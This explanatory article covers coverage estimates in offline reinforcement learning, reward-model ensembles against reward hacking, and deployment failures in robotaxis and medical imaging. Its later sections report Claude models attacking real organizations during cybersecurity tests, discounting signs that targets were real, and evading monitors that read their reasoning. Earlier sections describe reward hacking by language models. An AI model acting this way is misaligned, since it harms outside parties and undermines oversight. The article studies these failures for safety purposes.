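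Researchers trained an algorithm called DDPG on three fixed datasets from Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot. One dataset contained a million varied steps from an agent that added a lot of noise to its actions. Another contained a million steps from an expert. In both cases, the value estimates were unstable or diverged, and the new agent did much worse than the one that had collected the data.

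The third dataset separates the effect of coverage from the effect of choosing the actions. Two DDPG agents trained at the same time on identical data, but only one controlled the robot. The agent in control did better in every trial. When it overestimated an action, it tried that action and recorded the disappointing result. When the other agent overestimated an action, the agent in control might never try it, so the error could go uncorrected.

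Fujimoto and colleagues address this problem by restricting which actions the agent can choose. A generative model proposes actions like those in the data, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. The method therefore depends on the generative model to propose only actions that the data support.

### Penalties for unfamiliar actions

*Anti-exploration* leaves every action available but subtracts a novelty bonus b from the value of the next action:

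$$r+\gamma\,\big[Q(s',a')-b(s',a')\big],\qquad a'\sim\pi(s').$$

*Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) explains why it helps to subtract the bonus from the estimated value of the next action. Subtracting it from the recorded rewards would change little, because those rewards all belong to familiar actions, whose bonus is close to zero. The overestimates enter through the next action, which the policy chooses and which may be unfamiliar.

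Many of the strongest methods base the penalty on disagreement among several value networks, called critics. Nikulin and colleagues report that SAC-N uses up to 500 critics, EDAC up to 50 and RORL up to 20. Even ten critics would take a lot of computation if each had 80 million parameters, as in some larger agents.

Random network distillation (RND) would take much less computation, but Rezaeifar and colleagues had found that it did not separate familiar from unfamiliar actions well enough. Nikulin and colleagues repeated that experiment on data from a simulated two-legged walker, comparing the recorded actions with random ones and with recorded actions plus noise. RND distinguished the recorded actions from the others about as well as an ensemble of 25 critics did. The earlier code used a predictor with two fewer layers than the target network, which may have left it unable to copy the target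 even on familiar data. This explanation is uncertain because the earlier paper did not list its final settings.

Yet an agent trained with the ordinary RND penalty still did poorly. To find out why, Nikulin and colleagues removed the value estimate, so that the policy was trained almost only to find actions with a low penalty. It should have learned to copy the recorded actions, but with the usual network design it sometimes moved further away from them. The penalty was low at the recorded actions, but its slope elsewhere was too irregular to lead the policy there. They fixed this with a design called FiLM, in which the state rescales and shifts the target network's internal features. In a small demonstration, the slopes then pointed smoothly towards the recorded actions.

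This failure would not show up in an AUROC, which compares scores only at chosen test inputs, because an optimizer also depends on the scores between those inputs. The result also depended on how the predictor combined state and action. The four methods tested gave average scores from 67 to 100 across six tasks.

In *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) still consider RND's bonuses too inconsistent. Their predictor learns from several random networks instead of one, which adds an approximate count to the bonus.

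### Discrete codes in place of a grid

Another penalty uses pseudo-counts. GPC-SAC divides states and actions into grid cells and counts the records in each, but the number of cells grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the grid with learned codes. A network converts a state and action into 64 numbers, splits them into four groups, and replaces each group with the label of the nearest of 256 stored vectors. The four labels form a code with about 4.3 billion possible values, and the method counts how often each code occurs.

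With only one or two groups, training failed to converge, probably because too many different actions shared a code. It also failed without a clustering step that makes the network use nearly all the stored vectors instead of about 60% of them. Chen and colleagues found that the counter's counts matched the true ones in small grid worlds. Those worlds have few states and four actions, so the check does not show that the codes merge the right actions in a robot task.

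The penalty is β ln(t)/√n, where n is the count and t is the training step. Chen and colleagues intend the logarithm to make the penalty larger early in training, but ln(t) grows with time. The penalty can shrink only because n also rises during training. Since the dataset is fixed, n partly measures training time.

The standard benchmark, D4RL, scores a random policy at about 0 and an expert at about 100. The table gives averages for the 15 tasks with simulated hopping, walking and running robots that appear in the results of both Nikulin et al. and Chen et al.

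| Method | How it handles unfamiliar actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | No correction | 9.0 |
| CQL | Lowers their values during training | 70.2 |
| GPC-SAC | Grid counts | 78.5 |
| SAC-RND | RND with the FiLM design | 82.3 |
| SAC-N | Up to 500 critics | 82.5 |
| EDAC | Up to 50 critics | 82.9 |
| Discrete codes | Counts of learned codes | 83.3 |
| RORL | Up to 20 critics | 85.7 |

Some correction is clearly necessary, but the top five methods are too close to rank, because the scores come from different papers and the discrete-code method's results on two hopping tasks had standard deviations of 12 and 19 points. The differences were larger on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to cross a maze. An ensemble method called MSG averaged 83.6 on AntMaze, SAC-RND 76.6 and RORL 65.2. Nikulin and colleagues could not get SAC-N or EDAC above zero.

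### Reward models and their ensembles

The same problem arises when developers train a language model on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The developer then trains the language model to write responses with high scores, or uses the reward model for best-of-N sampling. Either way, optimization favours responses that the reward model overrates, a problem called *reward hacking* or overoptimization.

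*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of five small reward models. A much larger reward model replaced human judgment, so the researchers could measure the true score of every response. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

One set of experiments flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. In selecting the best of up to 12,500 responses, the true score eventually fell under the mean but not under the two pessimistic rules. The final true score was up to about 75% higher with an ensemble than with a single reward model, compared with a gain of about 30% when the labels were correct.

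Overoptimization was harder to prevent when training the language model. The pessimistic rules alone reduced it, and Coste and colleagues ended it by adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for departing from the original model. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which greatly reduced performance.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

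$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\ln \mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The average is over the plausible rewards r for one response. A very large β gives the mean, a β close to zero gives the lowest score, and values in between give approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. If five reward models score a response 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, the mean is 2, the lowest score is −2, and the approximation with β = 1 gives 0. If all five score it 3, every version of the formula gives 3, even if people would hate the response.

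### Errors that every member shares

Such agreement on bad responses occurs in practice. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences to build two kinds of ensemble, each with five reward models. Members of the first kind shared a pretrained language model and differed only in the random seed for their final training, while members of the second each had their own pretraining run. All the reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining picked different winners from 16 responses more than half the time.

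That extra disagreement was useful. On a summarization task, the responses scored highest by a single reward model beat the original model's in 85.3% of comparisons. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. The larger reward model that judged these comparisons was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of their errors.

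Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent reward hacking. After training for helpfulness, about 50% of the language model's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long when the model was trained for quality, and shorter, with fewer numbers, when it was trained for factual accuracy. All the reward models in the ensemble favored these changes, so their disagreement did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the responses far from the reward models' training data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

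Afrin and Shihab describe this with a simple model in which each of J judges has an error c + u_j, where c is common to all of them and u_j is independent. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb E[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

Adding judges averages out the independent part of their error but leaves the common part, c. Disagreement between judges measures only the independent part, and c cannot be recovered from the scores alone. If every judge overrates a response by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the response were 2 points better and the judges were right. Distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence, such as a human rating or a check of the answer.

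In the tests with real reward models, four judges reduced error about as much as 1.5 independent ones would. Five judges picked correct answers to school mathematics problems more often than one did, by 2.8 percentage points on average, but neither taking the lowest score nor penalizing variance clearly beat taking the mean. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so this was a weak test of the differences between these ways of combining scores.

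In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but with long training the reward kept rising while accuracy on the same kind of problem fell. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, two of them ensembles, and finds that none was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more, and larger models tended to be more overconfident. The comparison used fixed test data, so it does not show which estimate would stay reliable under optimization. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested one estimate during training. It gives uncertain rewards less influence on each update and reports less reward hacking on three preference datasets.

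### Penalizing atypical responses

A distance-like penalty can catch a response that every reward model overrates if the response is unusual. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) adapt RND to do this. They train a predictor to reproduce a reward model's internal features on a language model's ordinary responses, then subtract the predictor's error from the reward. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each rule picked one of 512 responses.

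| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the reward alone had reached 79.3% with fewer responses to choose from, so adding more responses lowered the score. The penalty prevented most of that decline. On the other two tests, the penalty worked best without the reward, so picking the most typical response was better than using the reward model. Part of the benefit may come from formatting, because in the example that Yu and colleagues analyse, the penalty demoted a long, wrong answer that also lacked the required final line.

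Training the predictor to reproduce the reward model's features worked better than using a random target, as in ordinary RND, where the best result at 512 responses was 74.9%. Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately but led to worse answers being selected, apparently because they were also accurate on unusual responses. Nikulin and colleagues saw the same problem when their RND predictor was larger than its target.

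The penalty measures how typical a response is of the language model, not how much relevant data the reward model had. This works reasonably well when the language model stays fixed. Training the language model against the penalized reward would change which responses are typical. If the predictor were retrained on the new responses, it would come to assign a low penalty to any form of reward hacking that had become common. Freezing the predictor would avoid this but give the language model a fixed target to exploit.

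### Triggering recovery on a robot

A coverage estimate can also determine when to interrupt an agent. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) does this for a robot arm that learns by trial and error to plug in a USB connector. Before each movement, a safety critic estimates the risk of a future violation, such as excessive force, and its own epistemic uncertainty. If either exceeds a threshold, control passes to a separate recovery policy trained on 200 human demonstrations of how to back away from trouble.

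The critic needs only one network, which outputs the parameters of a distribution over the possible risk. Its epistemic uncertainty is β/(ν(α − 1)), where α and β describe the noise and ν acts as a count, since doubling it halves the uncertainty. But the network outputs ν rather than counting records, and training directly adjusts it only for recorded movements.

Shithil and Liu tested whether a critic's uncertainty followed data coverage. They collected 200 trajectories from one region where the USB task often fails, trained critics on 10%, 50% and 100% of them, and tested every critic on the same 50 held-out trajectories. Uncertainty fell consistently as the share of training data rose. Few of the other methods have passed such a direct check. However, the test only varied the amount of data within one region, so it does not show how the critic responds to a region with no data.

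In a separate test, the arm learned the task in three sessions of three hours for each method.

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 56 | 71% |
| Recovery when an ordinary critic predicts risk | 35 | 68% |
| Recovery when SEVI's critic predicts risk | 32 | 66% |
| Recovery when SEVI's critic predicts risk or is uncertain | 15 | 83% |

Using the uncertainty halved the number of unsafe events and improved learning. The gain was much smaller in a simulated task where the arm had to carry a nut to a peg, with 310 unsafe events instead of 360. When Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and moved the cable in the USB task, the critic detected only 57% of unsafe trajectories.

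SEVI leaves the task reward unchanged, so the robot gets no direct reward for lowering the critic's uncertainty. This should give it less incentive to exploit errors in the uncertainty estimate than a penalty inside the reward would. But SEVI applies the uncertainty check only to the task policy's movements, so the robot still carries out unfamiliar movements that the recovery policy proposes.

### The price of too much pessimism

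A large enough penalty keeps almost every overestimated action from being chosen, but it also rules out good actions that are rare in the data. Suppose one of the 100 uncovered actions is really worth 3 and the other 99 are still worth 0. The estimates have the same random errors as before, and the estimator correctly marks all 100 as unfamiliar.

| Penalty | Average value earned if all 100 are worth 0 | Average value earned if one is worth 3 | Chance of picking the action worth 3 |
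|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 49% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2% |

Raising the penalty from 2 to 4 gains a tenth of a point in one case and loses nearly half the value in the other. Coverage is the same in both cases, so even a perfect coverage estimate isn't enough to tell which penalty is better.

The experiments show similar losses. Chen and colleagues attribute their method's unstable scores on the two hopping tasks to overly severe penalties. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues prevented overoptimization only by using a restriction that also blocked much of the possible improvement. Yu and colleagues also criticize an earlier method by Huang and colleagues as too restrictive, because it keeps the whole distribution of selected responses close to the language model's usual one. Its results did not get worse with more responses to choose from, but they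 rarely beat ordinary selection from a well-chosen number.

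## Accidents and failures in deployed systems

Coverage estimates can also fail when no optimizer is exploiting them. Failures outside the training data fall into three kinds, depending on what information the system had about the situation and whether that information changed what it did.

A *missing measure* means that the system doesn't estimate coverage, as with a lesion classifier that returns a diagnosis for every photograph. *False familiarity* means that the system's estimate rates an unfamiliar input as familiar. One of the scores for robot policies did this when the robot's reported hand position was wrong by 3 cm. An *unused warning* means that the system has evidence of unfamiliarity but doesn't change its action enough to prevent harm. A better estimate can correct a missing measure or false familiarity, but not an unused warning.

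Public records often leave the kind of failure unclear. Outsiders find it especially hard to establish that a measure was missing, because they need a full account of the system's design to do so. None of the cases below is a proven example.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. For its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data.

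The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 m away and travelling at 44 mph. The software then kept changing its label for her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the next lane and not moving |
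| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Two design rules made these changes dangerous. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that the woman was crossing the road. It also treated every unknown object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

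The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and even that label might not have been enough, because the design made no provision for jaywalkers. It assigned no destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use only their measured speed to predict that they would cross, and only while their label stayed the same.

The delay left the car too little distance to stop. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and increased the braking force gradually, so the car needed about 42 m to stop. The car was just under 50 m from the point of impact when the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, but about 22 m away when the software first predicted a collision.

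The software then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not just reduce its force. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

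The NTSB's findings support classifying this crash as a case of an unused warning. The software repeatedly labeled the woman an unknown object, but that label made the car less responsive to her movement. The timeline doesn't show why the labels kept changing. The classifier's training data may have contained few examples of people pushing bicycles across dark roads, but that is a guess.

A simple count of the available data would have given no warning. The software could operate only on routes that Uber had mapped, and Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Those trips provided plenty of data about the lanes and curbs, but not necessarily about people crossing between junctions at night.

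Coverage also explains only part of the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

On 9 November 2026, three Waymo robotaxis drove into freeway lanes near San Francisco that were closed for construction. The next day, another appeared to try to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November. The state called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard", according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving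 cars*.

Waymo reported similar failures from the spring to the US road safety regulator in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six events in April, its cars drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The filing attributes the failures to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

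That "and/or" leaves the kind of failure open. If the software recognized a closure but prioritized another hazard, the failure was an unused warning. If it did not recognize the closure, the cause could be a missing measure or false familiarity. It could also be an ordinary error on a well-covered kind of input, since the filing doesn't show that the closures were outside the training data. The November recall notice, which Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, refers to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so it doesn't settle the question either.

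In an earlier and clearer Waymo case, on 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The software detected the danger but responded too weakly.

Waymo's overall safety record does not measure these risks. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash per million miles, and robotaxis have 0.05 on ordinary roads. Suppose also that one robotaxi mile in 100,000 is in a closed lane, where a mile is 1,000 times as dangerous as an average mile with a human driver. The closed lanes would then be 20,000 times as dangerous as the robotaxis' other roads, but they would add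 only 0.01 crashes per million miles driven overall, lowering the reduction from 95% to 94%.

The eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a crash count. They are weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if each incident had a 20% chance of causing a collision, the chance of seeing none in eleven would be 9%.

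### A medical model on another clinic's scanner

Moving a medical model to a new scanner can change every input it receives. *Cross-Domain Generalization of Deep Learning Architectures for Cephalometric Landmark Detection* measured the effect on networks that mark anatomical points on head X-rays. On images from the same source as the training data, the best network placed 63.7% of points within 2 mm of the correct position, a common limit for clinical use. On images from another source, the networks placed only 6% to 17% within that limit.

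These figures come from a benchmark, not an accident. They measure errors but don't show whether an uncertainty score would have warned anyone, so they don't establish which of the three kinds of failure a clinic would face.

As in the robot tests, even a score that flagged every image from the new scanner would not show how much accuracy had fallen. A direct test of accuracy would be more informative. If a clinic checked one point on each of 20 local X-rays, it would expect about 13 to be within 2 mm at the original success rate, but only one to three at the lower rates. The paper recommends this kind of acceptance test on each clinic's own devices. It also found that retraining on a balanced sample from all the imaging sources reduced the typical error to between 2.1 and 3.5 mm for both sources.

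### Agents that discounted the evidence

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude language models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulated exercise with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. A later search found a fourth incident.

Anthropic first explained the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real targets for simulated ones. It revised this account in September after examining three of the incidents in detail, concluding that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

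The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of information from the incident without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of these pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified new evidence as real in only about 1% of the steps in its written reasoning.

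Anthropic then restarted the model from points within the incident and edited the evidence. When restarted just before it committed to its harmful plan, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs with stronger signs of a real system, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, as before.

The model stopped pursuing the plan only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet. After that message, it never continued by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

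These experiments support classifying the Mythos 5 incident as an unused warning. A novelty detector might have given the model another sign that its surroundings were real, but the model already had many and continued even after acknowledging them.

The other two incidents that Anthropic examined were different. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that it was using a replica of the whole internet. This resembles false familiarity, except that the wrong estimate came from the model's own reasoning instead of a separate score. The model stopped when it discovered the mistake, but it continued in most reruns.

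Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The model lacked information about whether it had permission to attack, and an estimate of data coverage does not measure permission. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often.

The exact percentages are uncertain because Anthropic used other language models to classify the responses, and the edited runs only approximated the original conditions. Anthropic also found no single cause in the models' training. It has arranged for METR, an evaluation group, to investigate the incidents independently.

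### Thresholds and false alarms

The threshold for responding to a warning should depend on how much harm an unnecessary response would do. Suppose a collision does a million units of harm, slowing down unnecessarily does one, and braking hard unnecessarily does 1,000. If either response would prevent the collision, slowing down is worthwhile when the chance of a collision is above one in a million, and braking hard is worthwhile when it is above one in 1,000. A car can therefore slow down on weak evidence and brake hard only when the evidence is stronger.

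In the Tempe crash, the software had changed its label for the pedestrian twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 80 m away. Steady braking at 2.5 m/s², about a third of the software's limit, would have stopped the car in time. However, the records don't show how often braking after two label changes would slow a car for harmless objects.

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms, but it was a mistake to reduce them by delaying the response to real emergencies without an adequate backup. Over 18 months, other vehicles had rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times, though this count doesn't show how often sudden braking was the cause.

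Thresholds from detection benchmarks would be far too sensitive for emergency braking. FPR@95 uses a threshold that flags 5% of familiar inputs, which would cause 25 false alarms an hour in a car that passes 500 objects an hour. If one object in 100,000 is unfamiliar and dangerous, and the detector catches 90% of these, about one alarm in 5,500 is genuine. A clinic might accept the same threshold, because it could refer an extra 5% of its patients to a specialist.

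The false alarm rate can also change when a system moves to a new setting. *Adversarial domain adaptation for false-positive reduction in hospital-to-robotic echocardiographic screening* tested a model that detects abnormal heart movement in ultrasound scans. The model wrongly flagged 9.4% of normal scans from a hospital, but 34.3% of scans that a robot took of 15 healthy people. A clinic would need to check the model's thresholds on scans from its own equipment.

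A language-model agent can have good reason to stop even when it thinks a mistake is unlikely, because the mistake could do serious harm. Anthropic once asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be a real outside system, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1% or 2%. Even the lower estimate would justify asking a person before taking an action that could harm outsiders.

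### Fallback actions and monitoring

A fallback must work in the conditions where the system will need it. Uber's fallback was an operator who spent 34% of the driving time looking down. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, but it also faulted Uber for not guarding against the inattention that automation tends to cause.

Uber's software had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate the benefit, but they support having a second system that can brake independently.

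After the crash, Uber made the Volvo system available during automated driving and changed its own software to keep an object's history when its label changed. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because this claim concerns a repeat of the same crash, it doesn't show how the software would handle a different unfamiliar situation.

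Waymo falls back on excluding conditions that its cars may not handle. After the flood, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from roads with a high risk of flooding, and in November it stopped using freeways. This works without a novelty score, but the company loses rides on many roads where its cars would have been safe. It also has to anticipate which conditions to exclude. It can mark planned construction on a map, but not a sudden decision by police to hold back traffic.

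For language-model agents, a check should come immediately before a harmful action. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 at that point which systems the exercise included, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs, compared with 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. A barrier outside the model is safer still. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

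A monitor also needs evidence that does not depend on the agent's own account. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behavior in tests.

Developers need to test repairs on the rare condition itself. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, and three cars entered closed lanes three days later. In June, Koopman had already questioned how the company validated such repairs (*A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*). If a repaired car still enters one in 100 of the closures it meets, a test on 100 closures has a 37% chance of finding no failures. It takes about 300 closures to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, and millions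 of miles on roads without closures cannot replace those tests.
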